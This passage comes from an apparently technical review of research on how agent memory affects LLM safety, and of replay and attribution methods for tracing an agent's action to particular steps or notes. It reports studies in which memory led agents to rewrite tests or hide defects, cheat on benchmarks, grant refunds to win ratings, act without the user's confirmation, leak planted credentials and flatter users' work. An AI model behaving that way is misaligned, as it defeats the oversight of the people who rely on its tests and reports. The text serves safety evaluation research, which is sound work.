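The condition about a match matters because two responses can differ by chance. Suppose memory has no effect and each response is unsafe 10% of the time. The agent with memory will still be the only one to respond unsafely in 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of probes. *ConMem* (2026), which also compares responses with and without memory, deals with this by separately checking whether the response used the memory.

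The rate q also counts only the responses that memory made unsafe. If memory made 10% of responses unsafe and a different 10% safe, q would be 10% even though the overall rate of unsafe responses had not changed.

A person checked 855 pairs of responses and confirmed only 81 of the 161 violations that the judge had called memory-induced. By that person's count, memory still clearly increased the number of unsafe responses, from 83 to 177.

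Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the false alarms raise every rate equally and so cannot create an upward trend. But by their own counts, the judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe responses written without memory and 16.5% of those written with it. If having memory raises the false alarm rate, more memory might raise it further. This objection is weaker for the Enron results, which also show the upward trend, because the judge wrongly flagged only two responses with memory in 186 pairs.

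### Results by memory design

The researchers tested eight memory designs on Enron mailboxes and on two invented workplaces, a medical practice and a university registrar, with about 4,000 messages each. The rate of memory-induced violations usually rose as memory grew, and it varied widely between designs. Several designs that search the whole history for related material reached 30% to 50% in the invented workplaces. A design that keeps only recent exchanges mostly stayed between 10% and 20%, however long the history. On the Enron mailboxes, the rates were between 5% and 15%.

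Designs that often retrieved summaries tended to do worse than those that retrieved the original text. In one case, the memory had combined two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, which appeared in neither of the original emails.

Shuffling the interactions in blocks of 50 left the upward trend largely intact. Shuffling them one by one did not remove the trend either, although the rate dropped substantially for MemTree, which organises its memory as a tree. So for most designs, the amount of stored material matters more than the order in which it arrived.

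None of these rates predicts how often an agent would cause harm in ordinary use. One set of probes was a random sample of ordinary requests, and the other was a stress test using requests on which at least one memory design had failed in a pilot run. The upward trend appeared in both sets, but the rates were lower for ordinary requests. If 2% of a company's real requests resembled those in the stress test, and the agent mishandled 40% of them and none of the others, its overall rate would be 0.8%.

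### Agents that keep their memory in files

Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran a similar test on OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms for agents that work on the user's computer and keep their memory in plain text files. In each of 20 probes, the agent finds a note it wrote earlier about a routine job, such as a health check, and following the note exposes passwords or other credentials. The researchers planted unique fake credentials, so a program could detect every leak by searching for them, without a judge model.

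Before each probe, the researchers filled the memory with up to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless developer work. In all seven combinations of model and platform, the violation rate rose with the amount of text, most for Claude Haiku 4.5 and least for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10% (two of 20 probes) on OpenClaw but reached 30% (six of 20) on SecLaw. No agent warned the user about the exposed credentials.

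The harmful note was the same at every length, so the increase came from the text around it. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that safety instructions may lose influence as the context grows, or that routine work with configurations and services may make credentials seem ordinary. Filling the memory with the same amount of text about gardening would help to separate these explanations, because an increase would be expected only under the first.

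### What to put in memory's place

| Replacement | What stays the same | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Model, scaffold and task | Everything memory contributes, including its length and its benefits |
| Neutral text of equal length | Also the amount of text | The effect of the content |
| The same entries in a new order | Also the content | The effect of order |
| The same store without one entry | All the other entries | What that entry adds to the rest |

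Emptying the memory store is the easiest control to set up, but its results are the hardest to interpret. In *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), removing the memory eliminated misleading answers on one task, but accuracy on a personalisation task fell to 1%. As the paper notes, this shows that the misleading answers depended on memory, but not which content was responsible.

Adding neutral text to an agent's memory helps an evaluator separate the effect of crowding from the effect of misleading content. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) describes neutral entries that match the real ones in template and length but do not change the fact being tested. The experiment adds two, four or eight of them to an otherwise identical store, and does the same with entries about unrelated matters and with entries that repeat an outdated fact.

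Removing entries one at a time can fail to identify a harmful note if another note contains the same advice. Suppose the coding assistant wrote in both week two and week four that it should update tests that disagree with the code. Deleting only one of these notes doesn't change its behaviour, because the other is still there, so each note looks harmless. *MeClear* (2026) shows that this can happen whenever harmful entries are interchangeable.

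Deleting every mention of an idea avoids this problem. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that kept notes during 30 hours in a simulated world. The world starts with enough blocks for two towers, but an agent can make more by throwing a rock hard enough. When the researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's files, the average number of towers it built fell from six to two, the number the starting blocks allow. Its scores on three other goals did not change, so general damage to its memory does not explain the drop.

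### Separating content from length

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, used two kinds of replacement history to find out why agents drift from their goals. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund, as in the later experiments by Menon and colleagues. The system prompt told the agent to reduce emissions but to pursue profit first, as a temporary step. The models, now old, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The longer the agents had pursued profit, the worse they were at returning to the original goal.

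One possible reason for the drift was the length of the history, which put the original instruction further back in the context. To test this, the researchers replaced the whole profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower than with the real history, except in Haiku's failure to sell the stocks that no longer fitted its goal. Length alone therefore explained little of the drift.

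The other possibility was that the agents were imitating their own earlier behaviour. To test this, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and the tool results with a sentence of random strings. Drift increased with the number of nonsense replies, and the models that had drifted most with the real history tended to be the most affected. However, most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

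Both replacements have weaknesses. A repeated token may be much easier for a model to ignore than a real conversation, so an equally long record of neutral trading would be a stricter test of length. An agent that copies the nonsense replies cannot use its trading tools, so it gets the maximum drift score even though it has not adopted the profit goal. The nonsense test therefore supports the idea that models imitate the form of their earlier replies, but it cannot show that they take on a new goal in the same way.

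### Safety with and without memory

Most safety studies compare an agent that has accumulated memories with the same agent when its memory is empty. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and distil strategies from its attempts. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without these strategies in its context and 54.4% with them, while the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat the memories as references, not rules, raised refusals only to 66.9%.

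This comparison has no control condition with neutral coding notes of the same length. Such notes might also have reduced refusals, because they, like the strategies for repairing software, would make the context look like an ordinary coding job.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves. In 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, the memory recorded that some shortcut had earned good ratings. None of the seven models acted unsafely without the memory, but with it they acted unsafely 71.8% of the time on average. In one case, the user had been shot, and a medical agent offered only reassurance and deep breathing. Because the researchers wrote the memories, the result shows how models respond to such records but not how often agents would write them.

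Shao and colleagues also followed one customer-service agent for 100 rounds, testing it with ten queries every ten rounds. It behaved consistently until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs show that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and they believe it had learned to link refunds with good ratings. Deleting that one record from the round-60 memory and repeating the queries would test this explanation directly.

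Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, gave models a memory that mixed correct and misleading entries. Some tasks were questions about subjects such as health and finance. Others were workflows in which the agent used tools such as email, and the tools sometimes returned private information that it should not pass on. Each case had three rounds with related but different requests. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses:

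| Task and model | Round 1, no memory | Round 1, memory | Round 3, no memory | Round 3, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Qwen3-32B | 50.5% | 85.2% | 66.7% | 89.8% |
| Questions, Qwen3-Next-80B | 42.6% | 84.2% | 64.8% | 79.6% |
| Questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.3% | 67.0% | 21.2% | 55.0% |
| Workflows, Qwen3-32B | 78.3% | 77.1% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Workflows, Qwen3-Next-80B | 77.1% | 78.3% | 88.0% | 84.3% |

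Memory raised the unsafe rate on the questions by 35 to 42 percentage points in the first round, but it made almost no difference on the workflows, where the rates were just as high. Without the no-memory runs, an evaluator would probably have attributed both high rates to the misleading memories. In one case, when Xie and colleagues used A-MEM, a more structured memory system, Qwen3-32B's first-round unsafe rate on the workflows was 60.2%, 18 points lower than with no memory.

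The workflow results also show the Enron problem on a small scale. Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate rose over the three rounds both with memory (from 77.1% to 89.2%) and without it (from 78.3% to 89.2%), probably because the later requests were harder. Without the no-memory runs, the rise could have been read as the agent learning bad habits.

Liang and colleagues used a more informative design, with three arms: no memory, a transcript of earlier sessions, and the model's own note about them. After users had told the agent to stop asking for confirmation during coding chores, it faced high-stakes tasks in which it should have checked with the user before acting. These are the rates of unsafe action in 100 scenarios from everyday life:

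| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 34% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 23% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

The transcript and the note describe the same events, so the difference between their effects measures what the model added or lost by writing the note, plus any effect of the format. For Sonnet 4.6, this difference accounts for 45 of the 79 points. For Opus 4.8, the note did no more harm than the transcript.

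Liang and colleagues also tested notes with opposite content. Some users had asked for kindness after a painful event, and others had complained that uncritical feedback had harmed them. When a user's poem was the weaker of two, notes from the first group made Sonnet 4.6 prefer it 55% of the time instead of 21%. When the user's poem was the stronger, notes from the second group made Opus 4.7 prefer it 24% of the time instead of 55%. All five models moved in these directions. Because the two groups of notes moved judgments in opposite directions, the effect must depend on the notes' content and not only on the presence of notes about the user.

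In another variant, the agent's memory file already contained neutral text when the agent wrote its note about confirmation. This text was a profile of about 1,200 characters on interests such as gardening. In eight comparisons, the profile changed the rate of unsafe action by at most 5 points. Because the file still contained the harmful note, this shows only that a little neutral text does not dilute the note's effect. A true placebo would have been a file with only the profile.

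Memory can also change whether a run produces a usable result. In the experiment with broken safeguards, a safety classifier stopped 47% of Fable 5's sessions without memory, 39% with notes and 91% with transcripts. Liang and colleagues counted the stopped sessions as safe, so Fable 5's unsafe rate of 0% with transcripts is weak evidence of what the model would have done if the classifier hadn't intervened. On ImpossibleBench, they counted runs that reached a message limit as not cheating. Notes raised Fable 5's cheating rate from 22% to 34% among finished runs, but by only one percentage point across all runs. Comparing only finished runs can also mislead, because memory affects which runs finish.

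### What ten runs cannot establish

Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, built an agent that plays the card game Slay the Spire 2. Its prompt has a separate slot for each kind of memory, so they could switch off one kind at a time. The agent won 3 of 10 games without any stored memory and 6 of 10 with a library of strategy guides.

If the guides had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The 95% intervals for the two win rates, 11–60% and 31–83%, overlap widely. The comparison also changed other parts of the prompt. When the rest of the prompt was the same, the agent won 4 games without the guides and 6 with them, a gap that chance would produce about 66% of the time. It would take about 40 games per condition to detect a true difference between win rates of 30% and 60% with reasonable reliability.

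Ten games are also too few to show that a kind of memory is useless. Adding summaries of earlier games to the guides left the score at 6 of 10, but the true win rate could still have changed by 20 percentage points or more.

Having few histories can limit a result as much as having few runs. For each model, Liang and colleagues ran 600 test-tampering episodes with notes but used only six different notes. Opus 4.8's tampering rate was 8% after five repair sessions, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen. Two unusually harmful notes would be enough to produce the jump at ten sessions, so the figures do not establish that the risk peaks there.

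Large samples do not help if the score changes for the wrong reason. *Mini-Psych-Agent* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with and without memory on psychological tasks and scored how well their choices fitted a model of human behaviour. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and people score 1, memory raised the average from 0.66 to 0.89. But for the two language models whose choice probabilities the researchers could measure, most of the gain came from more predictable choices, which the scoring rewards. In one task, which asks whether an item matches one shown a few steps earlier, an agent that always answers "no match" outscores real people. A safety score can mislead in the same way, because an agent whose notes make it stop using its tools will take fewer unsafe actions without being a better agent.

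### What removing memory leaves out

Removing an agent's memory compares the agent with one that never remembered anything, but it is often more useful to compare it with one that remembered something else. In the invented example with models A and B, clearing B's memory lowers its rate from 30% to 0%, so B's memory contributes 30 points in total. Replacing B's notes with A's lowers the rate only to 6%, so the difference between the two sets of notes accounts for 24 points.

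Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on the questions in MemEvoBench show how much the content of the alternative memory can matter. In the third round, its unsafe rate was 21% without memory and 55% with it. The rate was 80% when the memory also included feedback from simulated users who praised risky answers and criticised cautious ones. Comparing only the 80% with the 21% would put the effect of memory at 59 percentage points, but 25 of those points came from the feedback.

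Removing an agent's memory can also fail to reveal that a different memory might change its behaviour. In the experiments by Arike and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs with its own history, so removing that history could not have reduced drift. Some drift did appear when Sonnet continued a history from GPT-4o mini, although the differences were usually not significant.

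Probes on a frozen memory don't show how an agent's actions affect what it encounters later. Cao and colleagues compared agents that followed a fixed sequence of events with agents whose own choices determined what they saw. The best memory design differed between the two conditions in four of eight combinations of task and model.

For the same reason, a test with an empty store does not show how long the benefit of clearing the store would last. In the test-tampering experiment, Sonnet 5 needed only one repair session to write notes that led it to hide 54% of the defects. If the company cleared its assistant's notes but kept giving it outdated tests to repair, the assistant could write the harmful rule again within a day.

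Clearing the agent's notes may not remove all its memory. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a claim in a user's profile can remain active after someone deletes the conversation it came from. It also describes Kumiho, a system that keeps outdated memories for auditing but excludes them from normal retrieval.

The agent's files are even easier to overlook. In the handovers that Ganz and colleagues studied, Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks when it inherited a weaker model's files, even without the conversation. If the company cleared its coding assistant's notes in week six, the rewritten permission test would still be in the project, but the assistant would have no record of changing it. The next time someone fixed the permission check, the test would fail and make the fix look wrong.

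## Can an action be traced to particular steps or memory entries?

Removing an agent's memory, or moving it to another agent, shows how often an agent misbehaves with and without that memory. But after an incident, the company's engineers have the record of a single run, in which the assistant rewrote the permission test, and they want to know which step or note led to that edit.

The easiest approach is to give the transcript to a judge model and ask it to name the step. But a transcript shows what came before the edit, not whether the edit would have happened without a given step. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports a best accuracy of about 14% for such judges on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs. Newer models may well do better, but they would still have to guess how the run would have gone if a step had been different.

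Replay produces those runs. The engineers restore the agent to a chosen step, change one thing and let it continue. Shah lists five possible changes:

- Resample the step, so that the same model decides again.
- Force a particular action.
- Replace the result that a tool returned.
- Edit the history that the model sees.
- Swap the model from that step onwards.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) adopts all five and relies mainly on resampling. Deleting a step would leave the model with an unnatural transcript, and any change in its behaviour might come from the gap.

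### What happens to the later steps

An agent that decides differently at step 5 may also decide differently at steps 6 to 20. Mahale defines three effects of resampling a step, which differ only in how the later steps behave:

- **Fresh randomness:** the later steps decide again with new random draws.
- **Shared randomness:** the later steps decide again with the random draws of the recorded run, so they change only if the resampled step gives them a reason to.
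- **Pinned:** the later steps repeat what they did in the recorded run, whatever the resampled step now does.

Each effect is the average outcome over many resamplings minus the outcome of the recorded run. The pinned version is the natural direct effect for that run. Subtracting it from the shared-randomness effect leaves the part that passes through later steps.

Mahale works these out for a chain of four steps, each of which comes out as 0 or 1. The first and third steps are coin flips that affect nothing. The second step is a retrieval, also decided by a coin flip. The fourth is a tool call, which copies the retrieval's value 90% of the time and otherwise takes the opposite value. The outcome depends equally on the retrieval and the tool call:

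outcome = 0.5 × retrieval + 0.5 × tool call

In the recorded run, the retrieval and the tool call both came out as 1, so the outcome was 1.

| Resampled step | Fresh randomness | Shared randomness | Pinned (direct) | Through later steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step (inert) | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Third step (inert) | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

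With fresh randomness, the first step scores −0.50 although it affects nothing, because resampling it also repeats the retrieval's coin flip, which lowers the average outcome to 0.5. Resampling the retrieval has the same result. The two steps' scores match in every run of this chain, so no cut-off could separate the inert step from the decisive one.

With shared randomness, resampling the first step changes nothing later, so the first step scores 0. Resampling the retrieval changes its value to 0 half of the time. The tool call copies that value as before, so the average outcome is 0.5 and the retrieval's effect is −0.50. If the tool call is held at 1 while the retrieval is resampled, the average outcome is 0.75. So −0.25 of the retrieval's effect is direct, and the other −0.25 passes through the tool call.

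### A decisive step that scores zero

Shared randomness fails when the random draw makes the tool call take the opposite value to the retrieval, which Mahale found in 9.7% of 20,000 simulated runs. One of the two is then always 1 and the other 0, so the outcome is 0.5 whatever the retrieval does. The retrieval therefore scores exactly zero, just like the inert steps, and more re-runs would not change that. With the tool call pinned, however, resampling the retrieval still moves the average outcome by 0.25.

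Zero is the right answer if the engineers ask whether this outcome would have been different had the retrieval gone the other way. They shouldn't conclude from it that the retrieval did nothing, because it had two effects that cancelled each other out. Agents with a checking stage could easily behave like this. For example, a retrieved document might support approving an application and also prompt a later check that flags it.

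The two effects cancel exactly only when they have equal weight. If the retrieval had a weight of 0.6 and the tool call 0.4, the retrieval would score −0.10 in a reversed run where it came out as 1, compared with −0.50 in an ordinary run. The retrieval would then appear to have some effect, but much less than it usually has.

A step can also score zero because resampling never changes the action. If the assistant always edits the test after reading the note, resampling the edit produces the same edit every time. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often resampling changed the action. If it never did, the experiment tested nothing, and the engineers have to force a different action or edit the history instead.

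### Re-running the control as well

Much of this trouble comes from comparing many re-runs with a single recorded run. The control can instead be a second set of re-runs, in which the chosen step keeps its recorded action and the later steps are resampled with new draws. Both inert steps then score zero without any shared randomness. Keeping the retrieval at 1 gives an average outcome of 0.95 and resampling it gives 0.50, so its effect is −0.45. This is the average of its shared-randomness effects, which are −0.50 in nine runs out of ten and 0 in the tenth.

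*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) reports the same relationship in a simulation where several agents fight a fire. Sharing random draws between the runs with and without one agent's action changes the variance of the action's estimated effect, but not the expected effect. Mahale's argument that the choice between fresh and shared randomness affects more than variance holds only when the comparison is with one recorded run.

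A re-run control suits engineers who want to know how dangerous a note is at that point in a task. It cannot show whether the note made the difference in the recorded run, because it gives −0.45 even for the reversed runs, where the retrieval made no difference.

### Naming one step or dividing the blame

Shah uses fresh randomness and handles the false scores of inert steps by treating the latest step at which resampling still has a statistically clear effect as the cause, because the agent is committed to the outcome after that step. Mahale applied this rule to 60 simulated runs of the four-step chain, and the rule identified the tool call every time. The retrieval had the largest shared-randomness effect in 52 of those runs.

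Mahale considers both answers defensible. Shah's rule finds the last chance to avoid the outcome, where the company might add an approval step. The shared-randomness effect finds the decision that made the difference, which points to the note that needs fixing.

Which step the rule selects also depends on how many re-runs the engineers do. With 20 re-runs per step, they usually couldn't distinguish the tool call's effect of −0.05 from zero, and the rule would then select the retrieval.

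Neither approach works well when a failure requires two steps to go wrong together. For such failures, Shah estimates Shapley values, this time for steps. The procedure keeps some steps as they originally happened, resamples the others and measures how much the failure rate rises when it keeps one more.

In Shah's test, a run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time. The failure rate is 9% when neither step is held at its error, 30% when one is, and 100% when both are. Holding a step at its error therefore adds 21 percentage points if it is held first and 70 if it is held second, an average of 45.5. The estimates were 44 and 45 points for these two steps and about zero for a third, irrelevant one. Resampling one step at a time and running forward from there would attribute 91 points to the earlier step and 70 to the later one, although the total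 increase to be divided between them is only 91 points.

As with the weights and the state, the shares of blame do not show how much a repair would help. Each step gets only about half of the blame, even though preventing either error would have prevented this failure.

*CausalFlow* (2026) describes a method aimed more directly at repair. A language model proposes several corrections to a step in a failed run, and the step counts as responsible if any of them makes the run succeed. This can find a useful fix, but the step may not have been at fault, because a clever correction there can make up for an earlier mistake.

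### Why replays diverge

All of these estimates assume that the engineers can restore the agent exactly to an earlier state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in an environment whose tools fail at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed program, so any difference had to come from the restoration. They saved 24 states and restored five copies of each. The copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they diverged from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

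The snapshots were identical byte for byte, but they did not record how far the original run had got through the fixed sequence that supplies a computer's random numbers. Every copy restarted from the same earlier position, so the copies matched one another but differed from the original run. Saving the position removed every divergence. Engineers who compared only final scores would not have noticed the fault, because the program retried each tool until it worked and the scores stayed the same.

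Averaging over more copies would not have helped either. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses replays to train software-engineering agents, notes that more samples reduce random errors in replays but generally cannot remove a systematic shift.

The language model is also a source of variation. It can produce different outputs from the same input even at temperature zero, the setting at which it always chooses the most probable next token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to changes in server load. A server processes several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch, which varies with load, affects the order in which numbers are added. Computers round the result of each addition, so a different order can change the last digits. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that small change can alter which one the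 model chooses, and the rest of the output may then differ too.

In a test that Mahale cites, Thinking Machines ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. When the calculations no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

*Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) found the same problem with models for clinical agents. Repeating a call 20 times at temperature zero always produced the same text when the server handled one request at a time. With other traffic on the server, 4 of 12 test conditions produced more than one text. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also repeated identical requests, with the same random seed, to a model hosted by another company. None of the four calls they could compare gave the same answer twice, whereas all 34 calls did on a server they controlled.

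Small differences can grow over a long run. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, had GPT-4o mini, an older model, continue its own text for 30 steps and grouped the endings by similarity. Two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different groups about 35% of the time. When 400 tokens of steering text were inserted partway through, that rose to about 67%, so the insertion accounted for only about 32 percentage points. If engineers replay the assistant's run without the note and get a different ending, they also need to know how often the ending changes with the note left in.

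### Sharing randomness between two texts

Shared randomness is easy to arrange for coin flips but harder for language models. To choose a token, the software lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws a random number and takes the token it lands on. Suppose the recorded run gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and the altered run gives them 30%, 30% and 40%. A draw of 0.35 lands on A in the recorded run and B in the altered one. The two runs produce the same token for 80% of draws, although their distributions overlap by 90%.

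A method called maximal coupling achieves the full 90%, but it needs both sets of probabilities at the moment of choosing. In Mahale's simulations with distributions that overlap by 82%, maximal coupling always gave 82% agreement, while reusing the random number gave between 0.4% and 63%, depending on vocabulary size and how concentrated the probabilities were. Even 82% is low for a long action, because if it held independently for each token, two runs would agree on ten tokens in a row only about 14% of the time.

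Mahale tested this only on artificial distributions. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) applies shared randomness to real language-model agents during training to work out which of their decisions deserve credit.

Pinning the later steps avoids this problem but can produce sequences that would rarely occur. In the four-step chain, when resampling changes the retrieval from 1 to 0, the pinned tool call stays at 1, although it would be 1 only 10% of the time after a retrieval of 0. Likewise, if the engineers replay the assistant's run without the note but pin its next message, which begins "as my notes say", they measure its behaviour in a situation that would almost never arise. Mahale suggests reporting how plausible the pinned steps are in the cases where resampling changed the action. An average over all cases hides the problem, because in this chain that average is always 50%.

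Some steps are unsafe to run again. If the assistant sent an email or deployed code, a replay needs a simulated tool in place of the real one. Shah's demonstrations use only simulated tools.

### An error with two ways in

Researchers can also use replay to trace an error forward from the moment it enters the agent's memory. When an assistant tells a user something false, it may save the claim in its notes. The user may also believe the claim and ask a follow-up question that assumes it is true. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these two routes in 144 simulated dialogues about matters such as users' plans, preferences and routines.

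At the third of 15 turns, the researchers prepared two versions of the assistant's reply that differed only in one claim, true in one and false in the other. They separately chose which version to give to the software that updates the memory and which to give to the model that plays the user. This produced four variants of each dialogue, in which the error entered through memory, the user's next question, both or neither. Each variant then ran freely for 12 more turns.

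The answering models, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo3-7B, were small. Xiao and colleagues kept only the dialogues in which the false reply put the error into memory and the true reply did not, which left 125 for Qwen and 120 for OLMo. The results therefore show what happens to an error once it is in memory, but not how often errors enter memory.

The error's effect on the assistant's ordinary replies faded quickly. When the error entered by both routes, it raised the share of replies containing it by 58 percentage points for Qwen and 64 for OLMo one turn later. After 12 turns, the increases were 4 and 7 points. The error lasted longer in the memory, and the assistant could still repeat it when asked directly about the fact, even after it had disappeared from ordinary conversation. An evaluator who read only the assistant's replies would conclude too soon that the problem had gone.

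Entry through memory generally had the larger and longer-lasting effect. The interaction between the routes was mostly negative or near zero, so entry by both routes usually had no more effect than the two separate effects would predict, and often less. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the routes overlap, because once the memory has led the assistant to repeat the error, a misleading question can add little. In the earlier example with models A and B, by contrast, a worse actor and worse notes made each other more harmful.

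The experiment attributes these effects to where an error enters, whatever path the error takes afterwards. If an error enters through the user's question and reaches the memory a turn later, the experiment still counts its later effects under the question.

The scaffold affects how long an error lasts. In the main experiment, the model kept rewriting its memory, and the error gradually disappeared. When the memory instead stored each exchange as a separate entry, the false entry remained.

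They also tried to repair the damage. Three turns after the error, they restored the conversation, the memory or both to the error-free version, then asked direct questions about the fact in the remaining turns. The table shows how much more often Qwen gave the false answer than it did in the error-free dialogue:

| Repair | Remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 points | – |
| Conversation | 12.9 points | 27.5% |
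| Memory | 5.3 points | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.3 points | 98.3% |

The reductions from the two single repairs add up to almost the same amount as the reduction from the joint repair, so by this stage their effects barely overlapped. Xiao and colleagues call the first one a question repair, but it restored the whole dialogue history. Some of its benefit may therefore have come from removing the false reply from the model's context rather than from better questions. For the coding assistant, the experiment suggests that deleting the harmful note would fix most of the problem, but that the engineers should also start a new conversation.

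### Testing single memory entries

A memory store may contain hundreds of entries, and the engineers may suspect only one. The obvious test is to delete it and see what changes, but an entry can affect behaviour only if the scaffold retrieves it. Behnam and Wang express this as a product. For a given query:

effect of storing an entry = chance of retrieval × effect once retrieved

If the chance of retrieval is zero, the product is also zero, so the engineers cannot tell a harmless note from a dangerous one that the scaffold has not yet retrieved. Repeating the test does not help, because the model reads the same text every time.

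Behnam and Wang measured how common this is on two benchmarks of questions about long conversations. On LongMemEval, the scaffold never retrieved 54% of the entries needed to answer the questions, and on LoCoMo it never retrieved 67%. When Behnam and Wang randomly deleted entries from the store on LongMemEval, the retrieved text stayed the same 52% of the time.

They intervene on retrieval. The model's context has room for six entries, and the scaffold reserves some of these places for entries drawn at random from a chosen pool. The draws are balanced, so with 90 questions, two reserved places and a pool of 32, every entry appears five or six times. The estimated effect of an entry is the average score when it is present minus the average score when it is absent.

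Behnam and Wang compared random retrieval with random deletion by checking how often each method gave a needed entry a higher estimate than an unneeded one. Random deletion did so 54% of the time and random retrieval 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two methods did equally well on entries that the scaffold usually retrieved, so random retrieval's advantage came almost entirely from those it retrieved less often.

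Estimating an entry's effect separately for each question raised the figure to 78% on LoCoMo, compared with 58% when the estimates pooled all questions. But an entry's effect on past questions barely predicted its effect on new ones. The note about editing tests, for example, does nothing in most sessions but may be decisive when a correct test fails, so an average over all the assistant's work would make it look harmless.

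The choice of pool remains a weakness. The researchers made sure that their pools contained the needed entries, and the three practical rules they tried for choosing a pool found almost none of those entries. An evaluator looking for harmful notes should also work on a frozen copy of the agent, because random retrieval could expose the live assistant to the note that causes harm.

Explaining a past action is easier for the engineers than predicting future ones. If the log shows that an entry was not in the context when the assistant rewrote the test, the entry did not directly cause the edit. It could still have had an indirect effect, for instance if the assistant had read it in week three and written another note based on it.

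*Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Srivastava, 2026) tests memory entries one at a time. The model answers a question with no memory, with one entry, and with an altered version of that entry. The system uses the entry only if it improves the answer and does at least as well as the altered version. On 87 questions, scored from 0 to 1, entries labelled useful raised the score by an average of 0.307. Irrelevant entries lowered it by 0.009 and deliberately misleading ones by 0.033. The figure for misleading entries probably understates the harm they can do, because the model succeeded on only 3% of questions without memory, which left few correct answers that a misleading entry could change.

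Showing the model one entry at a time avoids the problem of duplicate notes, but it misses entries that work only in combination. On LongMemEval, Behnam and Wang found that accuracy stayed near 20% until the scaffold had retrieved every entry a question needed, and then rose to 73%, so most of those entries would look useless if tested alone.

Srivastava's method also needs the correct answer to each question, and it used these labels to screen out harmful entries in advance. It considers only entries found by an initial search, so it too cannot assess an entry that is never retrieved.

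### Scoring the history by probability

Replay is slow and sometimes impossible. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, keep the recorded action and calculate how probable each part of the history makes it. They show the model the history one event at a time, where an event might be a user message, a retrieved memory or a tool result. The score of an event is the change in the log-probability of the action when that event appears:

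score of event i = log P(action | events 1 to i) − log P(action | events 1 to i − 1)

They then score each sentence in the highest-scoring events. A sentence scores highly if removing it makes the action less probable and the sentence alone makes the action fairly probable.

In one of their eight constructed cases, a financial assistant instructed to be frugal recommends a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring event is an earlier message in which the user reports that an expensive laptop paid for itself, and the top-ranked sentence in that message is the one where the user says the laptop helped them earn $800. Five people marked the sentences they thought had influenced each action, and the researchers kept those that all five chose. The method's top-ranked sentence was one of these 94% of the time, compared with 81% when the score used removal alone.

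That agreement shows that the method finds the sentences people consider plausible causes. The researchers did not re-run the agent, so they did not test whether it would have acted differently without those sentences. They also used only eight cases, all written to have a recognisable cause, which gives little evidence of how the method performs on long, untidy histories.

The scores have two further limits as explanations. An event's score depends on what came before it, so if the assistant wrote the same advice in weeks two and four, the first note would get most of the credit. The scores also measure only the probability of the exact recorded action. Removing the note might make that edit much less probable, but the assistant might delete the test instead, and strangers would still get in. A replay scored on whether the permission check still works would count the edit and the deletion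 as the same failure.

Probability scores take little compute, though, and engineers can calculate them without restoring files or simulating tools. But the engineers need access to the model's probabilities for a given text, which hosted models often don't provide. In a run with hundreds of events, they could use the scores to choose a few candidates for replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would accept such scores as evidence by themselves only after someone had checked the method against real interventions on a representative set of cases.

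Both methods can miss a note's earlier effects on the agent's files, because deleting the note doesn't undo them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each task began with correctly repaired code, but only 36.5% when they inherited the code from earlier tasks. To capture the note's earlier effects, the engineers would have to replay from week two, before the assistant wrote it.

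## What must be assumed for these estimates to be valid?

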